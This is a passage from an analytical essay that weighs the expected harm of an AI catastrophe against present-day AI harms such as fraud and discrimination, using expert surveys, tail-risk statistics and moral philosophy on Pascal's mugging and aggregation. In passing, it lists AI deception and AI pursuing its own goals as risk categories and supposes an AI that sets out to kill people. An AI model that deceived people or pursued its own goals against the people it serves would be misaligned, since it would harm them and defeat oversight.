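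The comparison also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the century. If the risk over the next 20 years were less than a quarter of what an even spread implies, 100,000 death-equivalents a year would be enough to make present-day harms larger. But the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers suggest that the early risk is higher than an even spread implies. They put the risk of losing a tenth of humanity before 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, which in both scenarios is half of the risk for the whole century.

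Those answers can also be used to estimate expected deaths from disasters smaller than extinction. In the slow scenario, a 1% chance of losing 800 million people means 8 million expected deaths, or about 330,000 a year until 2050. In the rapid scenario, a 5% chance means 40 million, or about 1.7 million a year. The first result is nearly the same as the one from the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, and the second exceeds even a million death-equivalents a year. Both are low estimates, because they assume that the disaster only just reaches the threshold.

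If "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least one million people, the lowest threshold in the literature, its expected harm can easily be smaller than present-day harm. If present-day harm is 10,000 a year, a disaster that kills one million would need a 20% chance of happening within 20 years to match it. If present-day harm is 100,000 a year, even a certain disaster of that size would do only half as much harm over the same period.

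Subtracting AI's current benefits from its current harms lowers the break-even probability. If AI in cars saved 12,000 lives a year, the top estimate for present-day harm would fall from 47,000 to 35,000, and the break-even probability from 0.012% to 0.009%. If the benefits exceeded the harms, AI would currently do no net harm, and any chance of catastrophe would be the larger expected harm. But an analyst who subtracts current benefits, such as suicides averted by chatbots, should also subtract the benefits advanced AI might bring, such as preventing pandemics or curing diseases, from the expected harm of catastrophe.

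Counting future generations would lower the break-even probability much further. With Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure of 10¹⁴ expected lives, the break-even probability is 1 in 5 million, even if AI now does harm equivalent to a million deaths every year.

### Twenty-four risks and one severity scale

People who forecast AI catastrophe rarely discuss discrimination or fraud, and those who count such harms seldom estimate how bad they could become. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked the same 272 experts, from 37 countries, about both kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

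The list had 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments take cost-effective precautions.

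To count as catastrophic, harm had to reach more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable such as the global collapse of democracy. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
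| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment at 11%. Discrimination and fraud were among those between 5% and 10%.

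On these figures, familiar harms could also become catastrophic. With mitigations in place, the experts thought job loss and inequality almost as likely to reach the top level as weapons and cyberattacks. Some of their comments suggest how. A swindler might use AI to trick someone with privileged access to a power grid or a hospital system, and the fraud could end in deaths. Discrimination becomes far worse when a state uses biased systems on purpose, and one expert cited the Uyghurs in China. A comparison omits such cases if it counts fraud and bias only as steady yearly losses and assigns all the tail risk to rogue AI.

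The experts disagreed about how to count even ordinary cases. One described a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. This might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But the alternative could be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, and the expert wasn't sure whether that should raise or lower the harm attributed to the formula.

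### What counted as catastrophic

The definition of "catastrophic" makes the percentages hard to use. The study's scale puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a financial loss alone was enough.

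The catastrophe threshold of $100 billion over five years averages $20 billion a year. One expert wrote that AI scams already cost more than that. Another pointed out that a million software engineers losing $100,000 salaries for a year would count as a catastrophe, even in a future that went well for most people. The high guesses for present-day fraud and lost work, $110 billion and $100 billion a year, would each reach the threshold within a year. Several hurricanes have also caused at least $100 billion in damage.

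If every expert had applied the financial threshold literally and believed the claim about scams, the chance of catastrophic harm from fraud would have been close to 100%. With mitigations, the average was below 10%, so most of them must have either doubted the claim or had something much worse in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already do more damage than that each year. This left a gap in the scale, where a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

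The effect on expected harm is large. A 21.5% chance of a million deaths is 215,000 expected deaths, or 43,000 a year over five years. A 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion is equivalent to 2,150 deaths, or 430 a year. Those two figures span most of the range for present-day harm, so we can't tell from the study which side is larger. The gap between them also makes it hard to accept the argument in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks. That is surely right for a million deaths, but societies tolerate far higher odds of a $100 billion storm.

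One cannot use the study's ranking by "expected severity" either, because it does not measure expected harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines expected severity as a probability-weighted average of scores from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each level covers losses roughly a hundred times larger than the one below, but adds only one point. A risk that is certain to do severe harm, with losses of at most $10 billion, therefore scores 4, while a risk with an even chance of minor or catastrophic harm scores only 3.5, although its expected loss is at least $50 billion. In the same way, false information could score 3.44, almost level with dangerous capabilities at 3.49, when its chance of catastrophic harm was little more than half as high.

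The percentages for different risks can't simply be combined either, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-designed plague, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability.

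The experts specialized in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated the areas they worked in, all of which may well have pushed the figures up. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, presents the results more as a list of priorities than as a forecast. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes him calling them "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now".

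Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, where a catastrophe means at least about 800 million deaths. At that threshold, the lower figure implies 80,000 expected deaths, or about 10,000 a year over the eight years from 2022, and the higher figure implies 350,000 a year. A sceptical forecaster could therefore reasonably think that present-day harms are at least as large over this short period, while expecting the harm from catastrophe to be larger over 20 years or more.

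### Averages and rare events

An analyst can avoid the mismatch between money and deaths by estimating every harm in one unit from the start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. It calculates expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. With invented numbers, 1,000 attackers who each try ten times a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success would cause $100 million of expected damage a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the damage would be about five times as large.

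The method starts with an estimate of the damage from attackers who use little or no AI and compares it with an estimate for attackers who use AI. The difference is the harm that AI adds. Most counts of present-day harm lack such a baseline. Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems of the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The results are tentative because nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, while language models acting as experts made estimates for all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

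They also cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the cost were $500 billion and AI were responsible for a quarter of it, AI's share would equal 12,500 death-equivalents a year. Adding this would raise the top estimate for present-day harm to about 60,000 a year, although some of the loss is probably already counted under fraud. The break-even probability would rise only to 0.015%.

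Averages such as "damage from a successful attack" are treacherous when a few enormous events account for much of the total. A common model for such cases is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is more than k times the minimum size is k⁻ᵃ. The index a describes how quickly large events become rare, and a distribution with a low index has a heavy tail. If sizes are measured in multiples of the minimum and a is greater than 1:

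- The mean size is a / (a − 1).
- Events larger than k contribute a × k¹⁻ᵃ / (a − 1) to that mean.
- Their share of the mean is therefore k¹⁻ᵃ.

Small differences in the index matter a great deal. For events more than 1,000 times the minimum size:

| Index a | How often they happen | Their share of average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 event in 63,000 | 1.6% |
| 1.1 | 1 event in 2,000 | 50% |

With an index of 1.1, an incident database could look reassuring for years. If the sizes of the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025 followed this distribution, there would be an 83% chance that they included none of the largest events, which account for half of the expected harm. The average of the recorded incidents would then be much too low, even if they were counted correctly. With an index of 1.6, the missing events would hardly affect the average.

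Nobody has shown that AI harms follow a Pareto distribution, or established what the Pareto index would be if they did. If the index were 1 or lower, the mean would be infinite in theory. In practice, the world's population limits the harm, so the mean would be finite but would depend heavily on the worst possible events. Expected harm from fraud or false information would then come largely from disasters that nobody has yet seen, and a critic arguing that present-day harms are large would also have to rely on tail risks.

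Even a well-estimated index might not help with the worst cases, because extrapolating from small events to large ones assumes that both have similar causes. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* discusses "dragon-kings", a separate class of rare, outsized events that occur among natural hazards, cyberattacks and financial crises. Some may give recognisable warnings before they happen. An AI that set out to kill people would probably also belong in a class of its own, and no number of romance scams or wrongful arrests would show how likely it was.

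## Should a small, uncertain chance of an enormous loss count in full?

An expected-harm calculation treats a 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives as being as bad as losing 80 million for certain. Some philosophers and economists reject this equivalence even when they accept the probability and the size of the loss. Their main worry is that multiplying stakes by probabilities lets anyone win an argument by naming a large enough stake.

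### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays, and admitted he had no satisfactory answer. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between an unarmed mugger and Blaise Pascal, who values 2,000 happy days a thousand times as much as two happy days.

The mugger first offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal sensibly replies that bigger promises are less believable. So the mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Multiplied by the probability, the offer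 is worth 100 expected happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

If Pascal assigns the same probability to every possible promise, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to justify paying. One reply is that Pascal has no evidence that paying makes a vast reward more likely than refusing does. Some other stranger might reward people who keep their wallets, and the two possibilities cancel out. This is a decent answer to the mugger, but it doesn't justify ignoring a danger for which there is some evidence, however weak.

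### Every alternative has a cost

Fanaticism is philosophers' name for the principle that traps Pascal. It holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some greater benefit would be worth more at that probability than the sure one. Applied to losses, it implies that some catastrophe would be so bad that even a 1-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every death, fraud and wrongful arrest that AI will ever cause.

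Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* compares two ways to donate $2,000. Spending it on bed nets would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The money could instead fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's intuition is that this can't be right, but Wilkinson defends the conclusion because the alternatives seem worse.

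The simplest argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1-in-10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

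Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices must do one of three things:

- Accept the whole series, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse some trade in which a slightly lower probability buys a benefit as much larger as one likes, which they call timidity.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

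Timidity seems the natural choice, and it usually involves limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. The value of helping people here then depends on how close the universe already is to the limit, and therefore on things nobody can affect. Someone deciding whether to fund bed nets might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt, or whether distant galaxies are full of happy creatures. For losses, a limit also means that once things are bad enough, making them far worse hardly matters, which encourages wild gambles when the outlook is already bad. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for losses than for gains.

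Recklessness leads to paradoxes of its own. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 lives saved if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless player would therefore give up any prize they had just won, even a million lives saved, to play again.

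Wilkinson responds to people who simply find fanaticism absurd by arguing that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that anti-fanatical convictions get stronger with reflection. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, regards decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when it fails, as it does when the values are huge.

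Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that reasonable people may adopt a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but neither fanaticism nor its opposite in the most sweeping form. This seems to be the best available position. It also supports critics of expected-harm reasoning less than one might think, because Tarsney argues that in practice even fairly cautious people must very often rank their options by expected value.

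### Ignoring very small chances

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, partly because people live only once. Maximizing expected value gives the best average result over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for 1-in-a-quadrillion gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so the gains and losses can average out across them.

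That reply works less well for extinction, which can happen only once and leaves nobody to make up the loss elsewhere. But this is hardly a reason to ignore the risk, since a gambler who can't play again after losing has more reason to be careful.

The main difficulty with a probability cutoff is that anyone can split a risk into pieces that fall below it. A 1% risk over a century is about a 1-in-5-billion risk in any given minute, so a government that ignored every risk below one in a million could ignore this one by assessing it a minute at a time. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways carries an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who did that once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of being seriously injured.

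A defender of the cutoff can answer, roughly as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* does, that people should add up related risks before applying it. A seat belt hardly matters on one journey, but it matters over a lifetime of driving. A lifetime is a natural period for a driver, but the natural period for a civilisation is much less clear. The choice of period matters because almost every risk would fall below the cutoff over a minute but exceed it over a million years.

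A sharp cutoff also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. If the cutoff were 1 in 10,000, a 1-in-10,001 chance of killing 8 billion people would count for nothing, while a 1-in-9,999 chance of killing one person would count. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This prevents anyone from dismissing the risk of a plague by dividing it into thousands of slightly different plagues, each below the cutoff, but it still gives strange results near the cutoff.

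### How small is the chance in question?

Most of these puzzles involve probabilities far smaller than the published estimates for AI. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe over 20 years is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and a 1% chance is about 1 in 2,000. American nuclear regulators use 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for core damage. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. Both industries spend a great deal of money on risks this small, with far fewer than 8 billion lives at stake, and few people consider that irrational.

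*Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place for probabilities above about one in a million. The lowest break-even probability calculated for people alive today, 1 in 40,000, is well above that. So one can reject fanaticism and still conclude that the expected harm from catastrophe is larger than that from present-day AI, provided the estimates of catastrophe's probability are roughly right.

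Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, uses this reply against the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The title is a slogan for a safety-engineering rule that Price and Connelly had already used to answer the editorial. Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to the rule in general, but says it isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

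Price also argues that the two sides don't carry the same burden of proof. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is could be fatal. Courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, so anyone who wants to set the danger aside should be extremely sure, and *Nature*'s editors had not assembled the expertise to be sure.

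This is a strong argument for paying attention to catastrophe, and it answers an editorial that opposed doing so. It is a weaker argument for putting catastrophe first. Emergency rooms can tolerate false alarms because an extra examination costs fairly little, but halting a technology or diverting money from fraud victims may cost a lot. Price also relies on experts' probabilities, on the grounds that risk managers always have to work with rough judgments. They do, but a critic who thinks the real chance is one in a billion won't be persuaded by a survey answer of 5% that the problem isn't Pascalian.

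The objection has more force against arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of future people. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint, appealing to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. If 10⁵² future lives are possible, a 1-in-10⁴⁰ chance that the pint saves them is worth a trillion expected lives. The same reasoning could justify almost any purchase, as well as refusing to make it.

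Tarsney raised a related problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), where he considered whether anyone can predictably affect the far future. If people prevent a catastrophe now, a later event, such as another disaster that would have killed everyone anyway, may cancel the benefit. If such events have a constant chance r each year, the benefit lasts 1/r years on average.

As an invented example, suppose someone is 99% sure that r is 1 in 1,000 and gives a 1% chance that it is 1 in a million. The expected duration is then about 11,000 years, and more than 90% of it comes from the scenario that person considers only 1% likely. With more extreme numbers, nearly all the value can rest on a minuscule probability. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends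 on the kind of tiny chance associated with Pascal's wager.

A single person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is also very small. Shulman and Thornley judged that $400 billion of precautions would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $1 million has about a 1-in-400-million chance of preventing one. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million, the government should pay for the whole programme but no $1 million donor should contribute to it, even though each dollar reduces the risk by the same amount in both cases.

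The philosopher Petra Kosonen rejects this objection and two others, according to a summary by the Global Priorities Institute. One good reason to reject it is that it would also excuse nearly everyone from voting. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes this comparison.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached an even more extreme result in 2009 while studying climate change. His dismal theorem says that under certain conditions the expected loss from a possible catastrophe is infinite, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. It holds because people with limited data can't rule out a very heavy tail of losses.

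Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance of losing 10, a 1-in-100 chance of losing 100, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each step adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit if the series never ends. If the probabilities fell faster, to 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and so on, the same losses would add 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would level off at about 1.1.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, this would mean that a society would pay any amount to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin, and no society does. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that the expected loss becomes finite once the harm has a limit, and that a heavy tail then need not justify more spending than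 a thin one. Weitzman knew this and suggested a limit based on something like the value of a statistical life, but the answer then depends heavily on the figure chosen.

If only people alive today count, the series stops after nine steps and adds up to 9, which is larger than its first few terms suggest but still finite. So the theorem doesn't justify judging the risk by the worst cases alone.

The economic case for spending on AI safety doesn't need it either. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, describes a model by Charles Jones that uses the value of a statistical life and gives no weight to future generations. The main version of the model justifies spending more than 8% of national income each year to reduce the risk from AI, and some other versions justify spending 1%. Leigh concedes that nobody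 can specify the probabilities in such a model as an insurer would.

### Caution can favour either side

In many cases, people who dislike risk should worry more about catastrophe. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak sets out a theory in which people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a choice. They multiply a benefit by r(p) instead of by its probability p, where r is a function that describes their attitude to risk. A cautious person might use r(p) = p².

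For that person, a 99% chance that civilisation survives counts as 0.99², or about 98%, which leaves about 2% for the catastrophe. A 1% risk therefore counts about twice as much as it does in an ordinary expected-harm calculation, and the break-even probability roughly halves. This assumes that extinction is the worst possible outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has pointed out that if a long future might be full of misery, the same caution could make extinction look like the safer outcome.

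Many people also dislike not knowing the odds. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, most people would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. One rule for such people is to judge each option by the least favourable probability they consider plausible. Freitas-Groff's range for extinction by AI ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so a government following this rule would plan for a probability close to 1 in 6. That favours guarding against catastrophe, but it also lets whoever defends the most frightening estimate set the policy. The rule is also less helpful when people don't know whether a precaution would reduce the danger or increase it.

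Caution favours work on present-day harms if people fear that their own effort will achieve nothing. Kosonen (2025), in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares a charity that certainly saves one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average. The p² rule, which doubled the weight of a 1% catastrophe, has the opposite effect when a donor applies it to the difference the donation makes. The donor then counts a 1% chance as 1 in 10,000, so the gamble is worth only a tenth of a life, a hundredth of its average value.

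Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* that this attitude conflicts with wanting the world to go well. If a thousand donors all choose the safe charity because each wants to be sure of helping somebody, they save 1,000 people. If they all choose the gamble and the gambles are independent, they save 10,000 on average, and the chance that they save fewer than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

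An AI catastrophe is a single gamble rather than a thousand independent ones. If all the donors together cut its probability from 1% to 0.9%, there is still a 99.9% chance that none of them affects whether it happens. Someone who mainly wants to have helped a person therefore has a good reason to work on fraud or wrongful arrests instead. But the reduction would still save 8 million lives in expectation, which is what counts for someone who mainly cares how many people live.

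## Is the sum of expected harm the right basis for priorities?

Many AI ethicists would reject an expected-harm calculation even if every number in it were right. A sum shows how much people lose, but not who loses it, who caused the loss or whether anybody did them wrong. Philosophers say that adding up harms ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats everybody's gains and losses as if they belonged to a single being (Steuwer 2021, *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*).

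Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, direct this complaint at longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that it neglects already disadvantaged people and can seem to justify sacrificing the rights of people alive now to prevent a predicted extinction. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, object to adding up harms and benefits in this way. They favour an ethics in which violations of basic rights "cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere". Both groups say they take long-term risks seriously, so their objection doesn't depend on the catastrophe being imaginary.

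Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are more hostile. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 paper, which traces the ideas behind the race to build AI with general intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people building such AI harm marginalized groups, concentrate power, and use the language of safety to avoid accountability. The history is the weakest part of their argument, since an idea with objectionable origins can still be true, but the charge about accountability doesn't depend on it. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* suggests that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments.

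### Priority for people who are worse off

AI's present harms often fall on people who already have little, like the Dutch families who lost their childcare benefits. Prioritarianism is the view that a loss matters more the worse off the person is. One way to apply it is to take the square root of each person's well-being before adding. A loss of 19 for someone at 100 then counts as much as a loss of 9 for someone at 25, because each lowers the square root by one (from 10 to 9 and from 5 to 4).

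This corrects a fault in the dollar conversion, which ignores how poor the victim is. But the formula also gives death more weight relative to smaller losses. If the person at 100 lost everything, the drop would be 10 units. That is ten times as bad as losing 19, although the loss is only about five times as large. Many prioritarians would also be especially keen to prevent early deaths, because someone who dies young has had little well-being over their whole life.

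A global disaster would also kill the worst-off people. A 0.1% chance of extinction over 20 years, roughly what the superforecasters' estimate implies, means 800,000 expected deaths among the poorest tenth of humanity. That is 40,000 a year, nearly as many as the top estimate of 47,000 death-equivalents for all current AI harm to everyone. If a disaster killed only some people, the poor would probably be the least able to protect themselves.

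Jecker and colleagues also draw on ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethic that values solidarity and, as they describe it, allows some partiality towards people alive today. This partiality would be a reason to disregard Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives, but all 8 billion people alive today would still count.

### Wrongs that cost the victim little

Suppose a screening program rejects a woman because she is black, and she finds a better job the next day. She has lost almost nothing that an economist could measure, yet the employer has wronged her. Counting harm in death-equivalents therefore undercounts discrimination, and assigning discrimination a higher dollar value wouldn't fix this if the wrong isn't a loss of welfare.

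T. M. Scanlon's contractualism can explain such wrongs. On this theory, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a contractualist can say that torture is morally much worse than the same injuries from a lightning strike, because the torturer also violates the victim's dignity.

Müller and Spielkamp refer to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated rights as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do whatever the benefits. On this view, a tax office may not single out dual nationals for investigation, even if the money it recovered would pay for vaccines. But the view doesn't settle how much a government should spend on stopping other people's violations, because any budget leaves some rights unprotected, and killing people violates their rights too. A company that ran a 1% risk of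 killing everyone, without asking them, would arguably wrong 8 billion people even if nobody died.

Side-constraints are more useful as a limit on what people may do to prevent a catastrophe. A high probability of disaster would not, by itself, entitle a government to imprison innocent researchers. Nozick left open whether rights could give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", so it is unclear how firm this limit is.

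Müller and Spielkamp also argue that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method, because any small probability of catastrophe, multiplied by countless future lives, will outweigh those harms. This is a fair criticism of estimates that count all future lives. It applies much less to estimates that count only people alive today, because better evidence about either kind of harm could still change which is larger.

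### Can small harms outweigh a mass of deaths?

Anyone who says that present-day harms are larger because they affect so many people is also relying on a sum. Scanlon's best-known example shows the difficulty with adding up harms this way. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup broadcast for about 15 minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Most people think the engineers should stop the broadcast, however many people are watching. An analyst who converts harms into death-equivalents might disagree. If 50 million viewers would each pay a dollar to avoid the interruption, and a death is valued at $10 million, the interruption is as bad as five deaths and therefore worse than Jones's non-fatal shocks.

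Scanlon's answer is to compare people's complaints one at a time. No single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. But applied strictly, this method has trouble whenever numbers obviously matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from John Taurek in which the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same complaint against being left to drown, so under this method the lifeguard should apparently toss a coin.

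Contractualists have ways to justify rescuing the five, but a case suggested by Derek Parfit's work is harder for them. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for one day less. The lone sufferer has the strongest individual complaint, yet it seems monstrous to spare that person and let the million suffer.

*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) defends a compromise, the relevance view, which allows people to add up smaller harms only if they are close enough in size to the worst harm on the other side. A smaller harm is close enough if someone facing it could decently put themselves first. A person about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on preventing that instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death,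 because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

Many people seem to think something close to this. In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% said that no number of either harm could outweigh a death, and 4% thought that enough of either could. The sample is hardly typical of the public, but the public reacted similarly in 1990, when people were outraged that Oregon officials ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness had recommended that the state's Medicaid programme put tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis.

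Giving priority to the worse off doesn't prevent many small harms from outweighing a grave one. Voorhoeve points out that on standard prioritarian views, enough headaches still outweigh a death, although it takes more of them than under a simple sum.

The relevance view would remove much of the top estimate for present-day harm, because about 23,000 of the 47,000 death-equivalents come from fraud, lost work and discrimination. The figure for discrimination assumed that 20 million people lose $1,000 each. A loss of that size probably wouldn't count against a death, since it would be hard to sympathize with someone who let a stranger die to save $1,000. A pensioner's loss of a lifetime's savings to fraud might well count. If none of these losses counted, about 24,000 deaths a year would remain, and the break-even probability over 20 years would fall from 0.012% to about 0.006%.

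The claim that many minor harms outweigh a mass of deaths depends on adding up harms across people, just as the opposing claim depends on expected value. A critic who rejects such sums because they ignore the separateness of persons can't then use one to show that millions of small thefts and unfair rejections are worse than a catastrophe. The critic can still insist that a suicide, a wrongful imprisonment or a child taken from its parents matters, because each of these harms is grave even if it happens to only one person.

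The relevance view has a serious problem. Patrick Tomlin argues in *On Limited Aggregation* that it violates plausible rules of consistency, though Mann defends it against this objection in *The relevance view*. To adapt one of Voorhoeve's illustrations, suppose a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but no number of fingers outweighs a death. If one death is added to each side, the fingers no longer count because they are now weighed against a death. The side with the thousand cases of paraplegia then wins, although both sides changed in the same way. This matters for AI because its present harms mix deaths, ruined lives and trivial losses. Zhang (2024) offers a new justification for partial aggregation in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, so philosophers have not given up on a consistent version.

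### Victims with names

People will often spend more to rescue one trapped miner than to make mines safer, even when safer mines would save more lives. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, examines whether anything justifies this preference. The same preference could favor work on present-day AI harms, because some of their victims can be identified, such as people whom the police arrested by mistake, while the victims of an AI catastrophe are so far only an expected number.

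Steuwer discusses three cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In each, a government must deal with a comet. One way of doing so will certainly cost Bob Johnson, of Florida, a leg. The other exposes each of 40 million Californians to a 1-in-40-million risk of death:

- Dust: a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is.
- Wheel: a giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian at random and kill them.
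- Guns: 40 million guns, one aimed at each Californian, each have a 1-in-40-million chance of firing. There is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do.

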